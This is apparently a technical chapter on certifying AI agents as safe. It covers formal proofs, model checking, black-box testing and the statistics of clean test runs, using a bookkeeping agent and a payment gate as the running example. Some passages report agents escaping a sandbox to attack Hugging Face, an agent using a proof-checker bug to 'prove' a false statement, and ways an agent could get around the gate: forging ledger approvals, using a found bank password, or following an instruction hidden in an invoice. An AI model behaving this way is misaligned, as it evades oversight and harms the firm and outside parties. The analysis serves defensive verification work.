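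Dalrymple and colleagues already allow for an imperfect model, since they define their guarantee relative to the model and want it to represent its own uncertainty. A model can also be cautious instead of accurate. For example, the proof for the payment gate assumes nothing about what the language model will request, so it can't be wrong about that. This approach works well where the AI can cause harm only through a narrow channel, such as a payment system. It is much weaker where the harm comes from ordinary conversation, because a specification would then have to state which sentences are harmful to whom.

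Kang and Kim list four risks that remain after a successful proof. The program that checks the proof may have a bug, the mathematical theory behind it may be inconsistent, the formal specification may not capture what people meant, and the deployed system may be able to do things that the model of it can't. The first has already happened. In 2026, the developers of Lean, a widely used proof checker, fixed several bugs that AI systems had helped find, including one that an OpenAI agent had used to "prove" a false statement.

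Their main example of the last problem is from July 2026, when OpenAI was running agents on hacking tasks in an isolated environment that it had tested and validated. The agents escaped through a software package registry and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, running code on dozens of its servers. The tests had modeled the registry as a channel for fetching packages, but the real one could also be made to send requests to other machines. Kang and Kim conclude that a proof about the tested model would have been valid, but the agents would still have escaped.

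A monitor can check a certificate's assumptions while the system runs. Giacobbe and colleagues built one that effectively bets against the certificate, starting with a wealth of 1. At each step it stakes some of its wealth on $V$ rising more than the certificate allows. If the certificate is correct, these bets have no expected gain, so by Ville's inequality the monitor's wealth reaches 100 with a probability of at most 1%, however long it runs. The monitor raises an alarm if its wealth reaches 100. In their robot example, a slope missing from the model makes the robot slip more often, and the wealth tends to grow while the robot is on the slope. However, the monitor gets evidence only from states the run visits, and it needs time to gather that evidence, so a sudden violation can come before the alarm.

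A broader objection concerns systems that rewrite themselves. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that one fixed system can be certified at one moment. He proves that no algorithm can determine, for every system and every way of modifying it, whether it will remain safe after the next modification. He concludes that an AI can't be both general and certifiably safe over time. The theorem is sound, but the conclusion depends on the further premise that a general AI must be free to make modifications nobody can verify. A developer could reject every modification that comes without a proof that it preserves safety. This would exclude some harmless improvements, and how much capability would be lost is an open question that can't be settled by computability theory alone.

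By late 2026, proofs have become much easier to find, as supporters of this approach had hoped. In October, OpenAI published more than 700 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, many with proofs that Lean can check. This makes it more realistic to demand a proof for each piece of software that surrounds an agent. But the approach also needs an adequate model of the world and of the language model's effects on it. Events have favoured the critics on this point, because progress has been slower and better theorem proving doesn't supply such a model.

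The firm can use Kang and Kim's list to examine its own proof. The payment gate's invariant is simple enough to check by hand, so the proof checker and the mathematical theory are minor concerns. The meaning of *approved* deserves more attention. If the agent can write to the ledger, it could record an approval that no manager gave, and the gate would pay without violating the formal rule. The firm also has to make sure every payment goes through the gate. If the agent finds a password for the bank's website in an old email, it can pay bills there, even though the proof about the gate is still correct.

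## Testing systems with a known bound on their states

The payment gate stores three yes-or-no values, so it has at most eight states. Suppose the firm's testers can see the three values after every move but can't read the gate's code. If the gate has no other memory, and a given move always has the same effect in a given state, the testers can certify the gate for deployment C by trying every sequence of seven moves. With five kinds of move, there are 5⁷ = 78,125 such sequences. If none of them leads to an unapproved payment, longer sequences won't either.

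The reason is the pigeonhole principle: a run that visits nine states of an eight-state system must visit at least one of them twice.

**Theorem.** If a system with $n$ states can reach a violation, it can reach one within $n-1$ moves.

To prove this, we take a shortest run from the start to a violating state. If a state occurred twice in this run, we could cut out the moves between the two occurrences and get a shorter run to the same violation. So the states in the run are all different, which means it has at most $n$ states and at most $n-1$ moves.

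The bound applies to the shortest violating run. Another run might include a million harmless payments before the same violation, so testers have to try all the short runs rather than one long one. The faulty version of the gate, which lets a manager withdraw an approval after the gate is armed, fails in four moves (record, arm, withdraw, pay), and an exhaustive search is certain to include that sequence.

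The theorem also assumes that we can recognise a violation from the current state. For a rule about the past, such as "check the distance before booking", a monitor has to record whether the check took place. A system with $n$ states combined with a monitor with $m$ states has up to $nm$ states, so the bound becomes $nm-1$.

### Bounded model checking

If the firm has the gate's code, a computer can search its runs without executing them. Biere, Cimatti and colleagues (1999), in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*, introduced *bounded model checking*, which looks for violations of up to $k$ moves. For the requirement "always $p$", it builds the formula

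$$I(s_0)\;\wedge\;\bigwedge_{i=0}^{k-1}T(s_i,s_{i+1})\;\wedge\;\bigvee_{i=0}^{k}\neg p(s_i).$$

In words, $s_0$ is an initial state, each state leads to the next in one move, and at least one state violates $p$. A SAT solver determines whether such a sequence exists. The user starts with a small $k$ and increases it, so the first violation found is one of the shortest and therefore easier to understand.

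The method can refute some liveness properties, which no log can do. Biere and colleagues give the example of a three-bit register that should shift in zeros until it is empty, but shifts in ones by mistake. Once the register contains 111, every shift leads back to 111, so this finite loop describes an infinite run in which the register never empties. Similarly, if the bookkeeping agent can return to exactly the same state while an invoice is still waiting, the invoice can wait forever. Testers can't usually see this in a log, because two log entries that look alike may come from different states.

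To turn the search into a proof, we need to know when to stop. *Computational challenges in bounded model checking* (Clarke, Kroening and colleagues, 2005) defines a *completeness threshold* as a length such that a system with no violation of that length or shorter has none at all. The smallest threshold for a particular system and requirement is 0 if the system complies, and otherwise the length of its shortest violation. Finding it is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether the system complies. In practice, people calculate a larger threshold from the graph of states and moves, without considering which states are violations.

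Biere and colleagues had no threshold for one of their test cases, a circuit that shares a resource among several users. They ruled out violations of lengths 5 and 10 but could not prove that every request eventually gets an answer.

### Diameters of a six-state system

Suppose a simplified bookkeeping agent has six states and starts in "idle".

| State | Possible next states |
|---|---|
| Idle | Searching, asking, recording, backing up |
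| Searching | Asking, idle |
| Asking | Recording, idle |
| Recording | Paying, idle |
| Paying | Idle |
| Backing up | Idle |

The pigeonhole bound is five moves, but the agent can reach "paying" in two, through "recording", and every other state in one. If the firm forbids any of these states, a search of two moves is enough to find out whether the agent can reach it. Clarke and colleagues call this number the *initialized diameter*, the largest shortest-path distance from an initial state to any reachable state. It is a completeness threshold for every "never" requirement about states.

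The plain *diameter* allows the path to start anywhere. It is three in this system, because going from "backing up" to "paying" takes three moves.

The *recurrence diameter* is the length of the longest path that never repeats a state. The longest such path from "idle" goes through searching, asking, recording and paying, which makes four moves. Starting from "backing up" adds one more. The recurrence diameter is never smaller than the diameter and can be much larger. In a system of 1,000 states where every state leads to every other, the diameter is 1 and the recurrence diameter is 999.

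The recurrence diameter is still useful because a SAT solver can check it by searching for a longer path that repeats no state. To check a proposed diameter, the solver would have to establish that for every longer path there is a short one with the same endpoints. Biere and colleagues knew of no efficient procedure for formulas that combine "for every" and "there is" in this way. *Cost Optimal Planning as Satisfiability* (2021) notes that computing the recurrence diameter is also hard. It is NP-hard even with a complete list of states and moves, and harder still with a compact description such as a program.

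Some large systems have very small thresholds. *Survey on Parameterized Verification with Threshold Automata and the Byzantine Model Checker* (2020) reports diameters of 1 to 8 for synchronous distributed algorithms from the literature. Clarke and colleagues cite a hardware study in which about a quarter of the components had a diameter below 20. They name counters as the main cause of extremely long paths that repeat no state. If the gate numbered its transactions with a 64-bit counter, it could make more than 10¹⁹ moves before it had to repeat a state.

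In general, $b$ bits of memory allow $2^b$ states, so *Linear Encodings of Bounded LTL Model Checking* describes the obvious threshold as exponential in the number of bits. A formula that checks up to this threshold contains exponentially many copies of the state, and a SAT solver may need time exponential in the formula's length. A bound on states, like the time limits that Pérez-Acle studied, makes the question decidable, but answering it may still take a lot of computation.

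### Combination locks

Testing is much harder when the testers can't see the system's state. In 1956, Edward Moore described machines that work like combination locks. *Black Box Checking* (Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis, 1999) uses a version with $n$ states in a row. In each state, one input moves the machine to the next state and every other input returns it to the start. Only the last state behaves differently.

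If there are $p$ possible inputs, there are $p^{n-1}$ possible combinations. A combination has to be entered as $n-1$ inputs in a row, so each input the testers send can complete at most one combination. If they send fewer than $p^{n-1}$ inputs in total, they miss at least one combination. A lock with that combination would have responded exactly like a harmless machine, so the testers can't tell which of the two they have.

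With ten possible inputs and eight states, there are ten million combinations, so the firm's three million test steps could not rule out every such lock. With 13 states there are 10¹² combinations, and trying them would take over 31,000 years at one input a second. But someone who knows the combination can demonstrate the violation with 12 inputs.

Locks are the worst case. Peled and colleagues also consider machines whose moves and outputs are chosen at random. For almost all of these, a test finds any error in time polynomial in the machine's size, because short input sequences are enough to reach each state and to tell states apart. This agrees with Pérez-Acle's experiments on random programs. To prove that there is no error, however, testers still have to rule out the locks.

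### The W-method

Testers who know how the system is supposed to behave can concentrate on possible differences from that behaviour. M. P. Vasilevskii in 1973 and T. S. Chow in 1978 published a method for this, now known as the *W-method*.

Suppose the firm buys a payment gate from a vendor and can see only whether the gate accepts or refuses each move. The gate should behave like the firm's own gate, which has four reachable states: start, approved, armed and paying. As *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024) presents the method, each test starts with a reset and has three parts:

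1. A sequence that reaches one of the model's states. For the gate, there are four: do nothing; approve; approve and arm; approve, arm and pay.
2. Any sequence of up to $k+1$ moves, where $k$ is the number of extra states that the real gate might have.
3. A sequence that identifies the state the gate is now in. In general this takes a set of sequences, called $W$, but for the gate the single sequence "pay, arm, clear" is enough. In the start state, the gate refuses all three moves. If it is approved, it accepts only "arm". If it is armed, it accepts "pay" and "clear", and if it is already paying, it accepts only "clear".

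To see why the method works, suppose the vendor's gate passes every test. The first and third parts show that it has at least four states that behave differently. By assumption, it has at most $k$ others. While any of these remain unreached, extending the sequences from the known states by one move reaches at least one more, so $k$ moves are enough to reach them all. One further move tests every possible move from every state, and the third part checks where each one leads. The gate therefore behaves exactly like the model in runs of any length.

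There are at most $5^{k+2}-1$ tests:

| Extra states $k$ | Tests (at most) | Moves in the longest test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 7 |
| 2 | 624 | 9 |
| 4 | 15,624 | 11 |
| 9 | 48,828,124 | 16 |
| 20 | About 2.4 × 10¹⁵ | 27 |

If the vendor guarantees that the gate has at most eight states, the firm can choose $k = 4$. The firm has already proved that the four-state model never makes an unapproved payment. Fewer than 16,000 tests, none longer than eleven moves, are then enough to certify that the vendor's gate never makes one either.

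If the model has $l$ states and the system has $p$ inputs and at most $n$ states, the total length of the tests is at most proportional to $l^2 n\,p^{\,n-l+1}$. *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) describes such methods as polynomial in the size of the model and exponential in the number of extra states. Testing with a large model is therefore practical if the system can have only a few more states than the model.

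### When the bound is too low

Suppose the vendor's gate has a hidden defect: in its start state, it counts consecutive payment requests, refuses the first nine and grants the tenth. The counting takes nine extra states. With $k = 4$, no test contains more than six such requests in a row, so the gate passes all 15,624 tests. It might then fail in its first week of use, because an agent whose payment request is refused may try again.

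If the gate passes every test, the firm knows only that the gate either matches the model or has more than eight states. The firm could guess a higher bound, but *Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking* (Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) repeats a warning by Meijer and van de Pol that a guessed bound can be dangerous if it is too low and inefficient if it is too high.

The assumption can also limit how far away hidden states are, rather than how many there are. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024) proves that several variants of the W-method also work for systems in which every state is at most $k$ inputs away from a state that the first part of a test reaches. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) notes that these systems can have exponentially more states than the model. The firm might ask its vendor how long a sequence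 of inputs can be before the gate does something new. A gate with thousands of hidden states that are all two inputs away is easier to test than one with a single chain of nine hidden states.

### Black-box checking

The firm may have no model of the system. Peled and colleagues' method, *black-box checking*, builds one during testing. A learning algorithm by Dana Angluin sends inputs to the system and proposes a small model that fits the outputs so far. A model checker then searches this model for violations.

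If the checker finds a violation, the testers try the same inputs on the real system. Either the system violates the requirement too, or it behaves differently from the model, and the learning algorithm uses the difference to improve the model. If the checker finds no violation, the testers run the W-method with increasing values of $k$. Any difference again leads to a better model. If they reach the assumed bound without finding a difference, they conclude that the system meets the requirement.

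The time needed for testing depends on whether the system violates the requirement. If the system actually has $l$ states and violates it, the exponential factor in the running time is $p^l$, so setting the bound $n$ much too high adds little. If the system complies, the testers must also run the W-method up to $n$, which adds time with an exponential factor of $p^{\,n-l+1}$. Testers who have no bound can run the procedure for as long as they have time. If they find no violation, the system either complies or has more states than some number that depends on how long they ran the procedure.

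Pellen and colleagues evaluated the method on 77 models that earlier researchers had learned from real network software and industrial controllers. Where the full model could be learned, checking every intermediate model found violations with 3% of the queries needed to learn the full model first. On benchmarks based on controllers from the chip-equipment maker ASML, the method found 96% of the violations of safety properties, even though it could not learn all the systems completely. *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection* (Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes a system with 3,966 states. Models with an average of 29 states were enough to show that the system violated five of its 17 requirements.

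These results concern finding errors. Pellen and colleagues say that assuming a bound on the number of states is typically unrealistic, and suggest that the main purpose of black-box checking might be to find bugs quickly. Real systems are also slow to test. Learning a model of one implementation of SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, took two days, and about half of that time was spent testing the final model. The same task takes about 40 seconds in simulation.

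### Systems that move at random

When a system includes a language model, the same input can have different effects each time. Trying every input sequence once is no longer enough, because the system might have behaved harmlessly by chance.

A bound on the number of states still helps if the firm also knows the lowest probability a possible move can have. Suppose a system has six states and moves at random, and every possible move has a probability of at least 10%. If the system can reach a violation, it can do so in at most five moves, so a run of five moves contains the violation with a probability of at least 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. About 300,000 independent runs of this length would then all miss it with a probability of at most 5%. After that many clean runs, the firm can conclude at 95% confidence that a violation is *impossible*.

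The firm could not draw this conclusion from clean runs alone, which can never verify that a violation rate is zero. The extra assumptions rule out all rates between zero and 1 in 100,000, so evidence against a rate of 1 in 100,000 is also evidence for a rate of zero. Knowing more about the system's graph further reduces the testing needed. If no state is more than two moves from the start, as in the six-state agent above, any possible violation has a probability of at least 1% per run, so 299 clean runs of two moves are enough.

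Without a minimum probability, testers can fail even on a system with three states. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2022), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, show this for *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error how to act. Applied to the bookkeeping agent, their counterexample has two environments that are hard to tell apart. In both, the agent starts in a working state, $g$, and has two tools. One tool eventually takes it to $h$, where the accounts are closed correctly, and the other to $q$, where the ledger is corrupt. The agent then stays there. Each use of a tool has only a small probability $p$ of causing the move, and otherwise the agent stays in $g$. The environments differ in which tool leads to $h$.

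If the agent always uses the good tool, it reaches $h$ with probability 1, however small $p$ is. If it always uses the bad tool, it reaches $q$ with probability 1. But until it has seen at least one move out of $g$, it can only guess which tool is which. The probability of seeing such a move in $N$ attempts is at most $1-(1-p)^N$, and for any $N$ we can choose $p$ so that this is as close to zero as we like. To choose the right tool with a probability of at least $1-\delta$ in both environments, the agent needs at least

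$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

attempts. For $\delta = 5\%$, this is about 2.3 million if $p$ is one in a million, and 2.3 billion if $p$ is one in a billion. If nobody knows $p$, then nobody knows when the agent has practised enough.

Yang and colleagues extend this argument to every LTL requirement that isn't bounded. Under the standard definition they use, a learning guarantee requires the learned behaviour to come within any chosen margin of the best possible, except with a chosen error probability. The number of attempts may grow only polynomially as the margin and error probability shrink and the environment gets larger. They prove that an LTL objective can be learned with this guarantee in all environments if and only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a run has satisfied it.

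Bounded objectives avoid the problem because a very small probability has little effect over a short run. In 1,000 steps with $p$ at one in a billion, the agent leaves $g$ with probability at most one in a million, so its choice of tool hardly matters. Over an infinite run, that choice determines the outcome.

The theorem is about learning, but testers evaluating a finished agent also cannot reliably tell the same two environments apart. An agent that always uses the first tool never corrupts the ledger in one environment but is certain to corrupt it eventually in the other. If $p$ is one in a billion, the firm's three million test steps have a 99.7% chance of showing no difference. In the bad environment, the agent has about a 0.1% chance of corrupting the ledger during deployment B's million steps, but is certain to corrupt it eventually in deployment C.

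Yang and colleagues also tested existing learning algorithms on this example, with values of $p$ from 0.1 down to 0.001. The algorithms needed more attempts as $p$ got smaller. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work that obtained guarantees from extra knowledge about the environment. Brázdil and colleagues required a known minimum transition probability, and Fu and Topcu a known time until the system settles into a steady state. Another approach is to report the best error margin that the data support, but in the worst case that margin includes every possible result.

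### The number of states of an AI agent

A language model's context is the text it can read at one time. Suppose the bookkeeping agent has a context of 200,000 tokens, each chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000. The number of possible contents is about

$$100{,}000^{200{,}000} = 10^{1{,}000{,}000},$$

so the pigeonhole bound is a number of steps with a million digits. The agent's files, the ledger, the bank and the managers' inboxes are also part of the state. If each ledger entry has a time stamp and nobody deletes any, the system as a whole never returns to an earlier state.

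A huge number of states doesn't by itself imply a large completeness threshold. One email from a supplier can put almost any text of moderate length into the context, so a great many contexts may be one step from the start. For faults that depend on a single email, the firm's tests of 1,000 steps might be long enough, but the firm would have to try every possible email. The systems in Pellen and colleagues' benchmarks had up to 200 inputs, which was already enough to limit the W-method and similar methods to $k = 2$.

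Assuming a minimum probability does not help much either. Even if the firm's software prevented the model from choosing any token with a probability below 1%, a harmful tool call of 50 tokens could still have a probability of 0.01⁵⁰, or 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is too small for any test to exclude.

### When a small model can stand for a large system

Peled and colleagues suggest that $n$ should measure the complexity of the system *with respect to the requirement*. A telephone switch may run on millions of lines of code but behave like a small machine with respect to call waiting. To use this idea, the firm needs an *abstraction*, which maps each state of the real system to a state of a small model. What the abstraction must preserve depends on how the firm plans to use it.

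If the firm wants a proof that the small model never violates the rule to cover the real system too, the abstraction must meet three conditions. Every initial state of the real system must correspond to an initial state of the model. Whenever the real system can move from one state to another, the model must be able to make the corresponding move. Every violation in the real system must also be a violation in the model. We can then translate any violating run of the real system, step by step, into a violating run of the model, so if the model has none, neither does the real system.

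The model may have additional runs. These can cause false alarms, but they can't hide a violation.

The payment gate meets these conditions because the agent's context affects only which moves the agent requests, and the model of the gate covers every possible request. For the payment rule, all 10¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ contexts can share the same four states.

If the firm instead wants to draw conclusions from tests, it needs a stronger condition. A test visits one real state, and the firm applies the result to every state in the same group. This is justified only if, for each input, all the states in the group give the same output and move to the same next group. If the system is random, the probabilities must also match.

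Suppose the firm groups the agent's contexts by whether the current invoice has an approval and whether its amount is above $1,000. This gives four groups, and 3,000 runs could visit each one many times. But two contexts in the same group can contain different invoices, one of which includes a hidden instruction to send the payment to another account. Tests with ordinary invoices don't show whether the agent would follow that instruction or ignore it.

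The same problem can arise in the software that connects a test to the system. In black-box checking, an *adapter* translates an abstract input such as "send an invoice" into a concrete one. Pellen and colleagues say such abstractions make the method practical for realistic systems. Choosing one concrete message for each abstract input can be reasonable for a network protocol, because its specification defines which parts of a message matter. But a language model processes the entire invoice, and any word in it might affect the output.

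The firm can test an abstraction by looking for two states in the same group that respond differently to the same input. Finding such a pair shows that the abstraction is wrong for this purpose, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is right, however many pairs the firm tests. The firm can show that the abstraction is right for the gate by reading the code, which never uses the agent's context, but it has no comparable argument for the language model.

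## How much testing a given deployment length requires

The firm can prove its rule for the payment gate, but it has neither a proof nor a usable bound on the number of states for the language model behind the gate. The 3,000 clean runs are still evidence that violations are rare, and the firm can use statistics to estimate how rare. Whether the estimated rate is low enough depends on how long the firm wants to rely on the agent.

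### Runs as long as the tests

In deployment A, every run stops at 1,000 steps, as every test run did. We assume for now that the invoices, the tools and the model are also the same as in the test.

Let $p$ be the probability that a run contains a violation. If the runs are independent, $n$ runs are all clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean test would have a probability of exactly 5%:

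$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation, which statisticians call the *rule of three*, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For the firm's 3,000 runs, it gives 0.1%, or one run in 1,000.

The same calculation appears in debates about self-driving cars. US drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles. According to a calculation cited in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022), self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no worse than human drivers.

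A risk of 0.1% per run sounds small, but deployment A has 1,000 runs a year. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) predicts the number of failures in use by multiplying the number of queries by the measured failure probability. For A, this gives one expected violation in the first year if the risk is as high as the bound. The probability of at least one violation in $m$ runs is $1-(1-p)^m$, and inserting the bound on $p$ gives

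$$1-0.05^{\,m/n}.$$

With $m = 1{,}000$ and $n = 3{,}000$, this is 63%. Stopping each run at 1,000 steps limits the length of each run but not the number of runs, so the risk still accumulates across runs.

The 63% is the largest risk that the test does not rule out, rather than a forecast, and the agent may be much safer than that. To reduce this bound, which depends only on the ratio of $n$ to $m$, the firm needs more clean runs.

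| Bound on the chance of any violation | Clean test runs per deployed run | Clean test runs for A's first year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | About 4,300 |
| 10% | 28 | About 28,400 |
| 5% | 58 | About 58,400 |
| 1% | 298 | About 298,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,994 | About 3 million |

The low bounds in this table don't require the deployed runs to be independent. If each run has a risk of at most $p$, the chance of any violation in $m$ runs is at most $mp$, even if violations cluster. For a bound of 1%, this rougher method requires 300,000 clean runs instead of 298,000. Independence matters much more among the test runs. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites earlier calculations in which small departures from independence significantly affected the conclusions.

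### Runs longer than the tests

Deployment B is one run of a million steps, and the firm's testers never saw a run go past step 1,000. To get a bound for B from these tests, the firm has to assume something about the later steps.

The *hazard* at step $t$, written $h_t$, is the probability that the first violation occurs at that step, given that none has occurred before. The simplest assumption is that the hazard has the same value $h$ at every step. Under this assumption, 3,000 runs of 1,000 steps are as informative as one run of three million steps.

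Under this assumption, the rule of three gives an upper bound on $h$ of about one in a million. B is a third as long as the three-million-step test, so the upper bound on the chance of at least one violation is again 63%. To lower that bound to 1%, the firm needs about 298 million clean steps.

The firm could also test B without assuming a constant hazard, by making each test run a million steps long. Three clean runs give a bound of 63%, and 299 give 1%. Both tests take almost exactly as many steps in total as before, so the only benefit of assuming a constant hazard is that the firm can divide the steps into short runs, which many copies of the agent can do at the same time. A single million-step run takes eleven and a half days at one step a second, however many copies the firm has. If the firm can wait that long, it should choose the long runs, because they would also reveal a fault that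 begins at step 40,000.

### Rising and falling hazards

If the hazard changes with time, the probability of getting through $T$ steps without a violation is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-h_t)\;\approx\;e^{-(h_1+h_2+\dots+h_T)},$$

where the approximation holds if the hazards are small. The sum in the exponent is the total hazard. The firm's 3,000 clean runs limit the total over the first 1,000 steps to about 0.001, and the bound for B depends on how much the total grows between step 1,000 and step one million.

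The table shows this for four shapes. In each case, $c$ is the largest constant that the test has not ruled out at 95% confidence.

| Hazard at step $t$ | Total over a million steps, compared with the first 1,000 | Bound for deployment B |
|---|---|---|
| $c\,t$ (rises steadily) | About a million times as large | Practically 100% |
| $c$ (constant) | 1,000 times as large | 63% |
| $c/t$ (falls) | 1.9 times as large | 0.19% |
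| $c/t^2$ (falls faster) | 1.0006 times as large | 0.1% |

If the hazard rises in proportion to $t$, an agent that just meets the test's bound has a 50% chance of a violation by about step 26,000. The firm has no recorded violations, so it cannot tell from its logs which shape is right. If it assumes nothing about the shape, the bound for B is 100%, because the hazard could be zero for 1,000 steps and then jump.

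Although a growing ledger is one reason to expect the hazard to rise, debugging is a reason to expect it to fall. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the faults that cause failures most often tend to show up first. If programmers remove each fault as it appears, the remaining faults are those that rarely cause failures. In one set of data on large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

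This improvement slows down. In Littlewood and Strigini's data on a command and control system, the testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The failure rate therefore fell more slowly than $1/t$. The bookkeeping agent isn't repaired during a run, so the firm would need another argument for a falling hazard.

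The firm could try to measure the hazard late in a run. In the same year, Butler and Finelli pointed out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that, for each time of interest, testers must put the system into a random state typical of that time and then give it random inputs. For the bookkeeping agent, this means starting tests with the kind of ledger, files and context it would have after 500,000 steps, and the most reliable way to find out what those look like is to let it run for that many steps.

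### Runs without end

For deployment C, the product above has infinitely many factors. The agent has a positive chance of never violating the rule if and only if no hazard equals 1 and the hazards have a finite sum.

The proof uses two inequalities. Since $1-x \le e^{-x}$, the chance of surviving $T$ steps is at most $e^{-(h_1+\dots+h_T)}$, which tends to zero if the sum is infinite. If the sum is finite, we can choose a step $N$ after which the remaining hazards add up to less than ½. The chance of a violation after step $N$ can't exceed that remaining sum, so the chance of surviving all the later steps is more than ½. The chance of surviving the first $N$ steps is positive, since it is a product of finitely many positive numbers. Multiplying these two survival chances gives a positive chance of surviving forever.

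For three of the four shapes in the table, the sum is infinite, so a violation in deployment C is certain however small $c$ is, though it may happen very late. With hazard $c/t$, for example, an agent that just meets the test's bound reaches a 50% chance of a violation only after about $10^{2256}$ steps. With hazard $c/t^2$, the sum is finite, and the bound for C is 0.1%, the same as for B.

Two hazards that are easy to calculate show how sharp the distinction is:

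$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\left(1-\frac{1}{(t+1)^2}\right)=\frac{T+2}{2(T+1)}\to\frac12, \qquad \prod_{t=1}^{T}\left(1-\frac{1}{t+1}\right)=\frac{1}{T+1}\to 0.$$

An agent with the hazard $1/(t+1)^2$ has a 50% chance of never violating the rule. With $1/(t+1)$, it has none.

No finite test can show which kind of hazard an agent has. Consider an agent whose hazard is $1/(t+1)^2$ up to step 1,000 and $1/(t+1)$ after that. In runs of 1,000 steps, it behaves exactly like an agent whose hazard is $1/(t+1)^2$ throughout, so the firm couldn't tell them apart even with unlimited test runs of that length. Yet the first agent is certain to fail eventually, while the second has a 50% chance of surviving forever. Longer tests have the same problem, because the switch could come at a later step.

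A bound for C therefore has to come from knowledge of how the system works. We had such a bound for the account whose balance tended to grow, because the hazard shrinks quickly as the balance rises. A proof like the one for the payment gate is even better, since it shows that every hazard is zero.

### A random end date

In practice, the firm will eventually shut the agent down, even if nobody knows when. If the firm knows the *average* length of a run, it can again get a bound.

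Let $N$ be the number of steps until the shutdown and $\mu$ its mean. Suppose that at every step of a run that is still going, the hazard is at most $h$. The first violation can occur at step $t$ only if the run lasts that long, so its probability is at most $h\Pr(N \ge t)$. Adding up over all steps gives

$$\Pr(\text{violation before the shutdown}) \;\le\; h\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\Pr(N\ge t) \;=\; h\mu.$$

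The sum equals the mean because a run of length $N$ satisfies $N \ge t$ for exactly $N$ values of $t$. If $h$ stays within the firm's limit of one in a million at every step, the bound is 1% for a mean of 10,000 steps and 10% for a mean of 100,000.

The bound is slightly tighter if the hazard is constant and the shutdown date doesn't depend on the agent's behaviour. The chance of surviving $N$ steps, $(1-h)^N$, falls steeply at first and then levels off. An early shutdown therefore reduces the risk by more than an equally late one increases it, so a fixed end date carries the highest risk of all end dates with the same mean. With a mean of a million steps, the bound is at most the 63% that applies to B. If the shutdown is equally likely at every step, the bound is 50%, because the violation and the shutdown are then equally likely to come first.

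If runs are usually much shorter than the tests, the firm doesn't need any assumption about late steps. If the mean run length is 10 steps, at most 1% of runs can last longer than 1,000 steps, since otherwise those runs alone would push the mean above 10. Even if all of those long runs contain a violation, the risk per run is at most 1% plus the 0.1% from the test.

All these bounds depend on the mean, which a few very long runs can dominate. A firm that replaced nine systems after one year each and a tenth after 30 years has a mean deployment length of 3.9 years. If it had kept records of only those nine, it would have estimated a mean of one year.

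### The odds after a clean record

A manager deciding about deployment B may want to know how likely a violation is, not only which risks the test has excluded. Bayesian statistics can provide this probability, but it needs a *prior*, a distribution describing how plausible each hazard was before the test.

One traditional choice is to treat every constant hazard $h$ between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. The probability of $n$ safe steps is $(1-h)^n$, so after $n$ safe steps the probability that the next $m$ are also safe is

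$$\frac{\int_0^1 (1-h)^{n+m}\,dh}{\int_0^1 (1-h)^{n}\,dh} \;=\; \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

For $m = 1$ this is Laplace's *rule of succession*. For $m = n+1$ it equals ½, so an agent that has run without a violation has about even odds of running that long again without one. After three million clean steps, the agent has a 75% chance of completing deployment B without a violation. To raise this to 99%, the firm would need about 99 clean test steps for each deployed step. The 95% confidence bound required 298, because it has to hold for every hazard the test hasn't excluded instead of averaging over them.

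For deployment C, $m$ is infinite and the formula gives zero, however long the clean record is. After $n$ safe steps, the predicted chance of a violation at the next step is $1/(n+2)$. This predicted hazard falls over time, even though we assumed that the agent's actual hazard is constant, because each safe step makes higher values of $h$ less plausible. But it falls only as fast as $1/n$, so its sum over all future steps is infinite. An agent with a constant hazard can survive forever only if $h$ is exactly zero, and the uniform prior gives that case a probability of zero.

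### Requirements beyond any feasible test

Littlewood and Strigini used this kind of calculation to examine the strictest requirements on software. The best known is that a civil aircraft should have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. They defended this requirement as reasonable, since it allows about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They asked whether anyone could show that a system meets it.

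With a uniform prior on the failure rate, a system that has run for $t_0$ hours without failing has a probability of $t_0/(t_0+t)$ of surviving another $t$ hours. To have even odds of surviving another billion hours, it would first need to run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failing.

A more optimistic prior helps less than we might expect. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who wants to be 50% confident, after a test of only 1,000 hours, that a system will last a million hours. In one of their examples of a prior that allows this, the observer is 46% confident before the test, so nearly all the confidence comes from the prior.

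They also considered other evidence, such as a development method's good record. If the method has produced $n$ successful systems and no failures, the rule of succession gives the next one a chance of success of $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes this is 92%, which leaves a considerable chance that the new system falls short. They attributed the problem to a "paucity of evidence" and concluded that better statistical techniques would not solve it.

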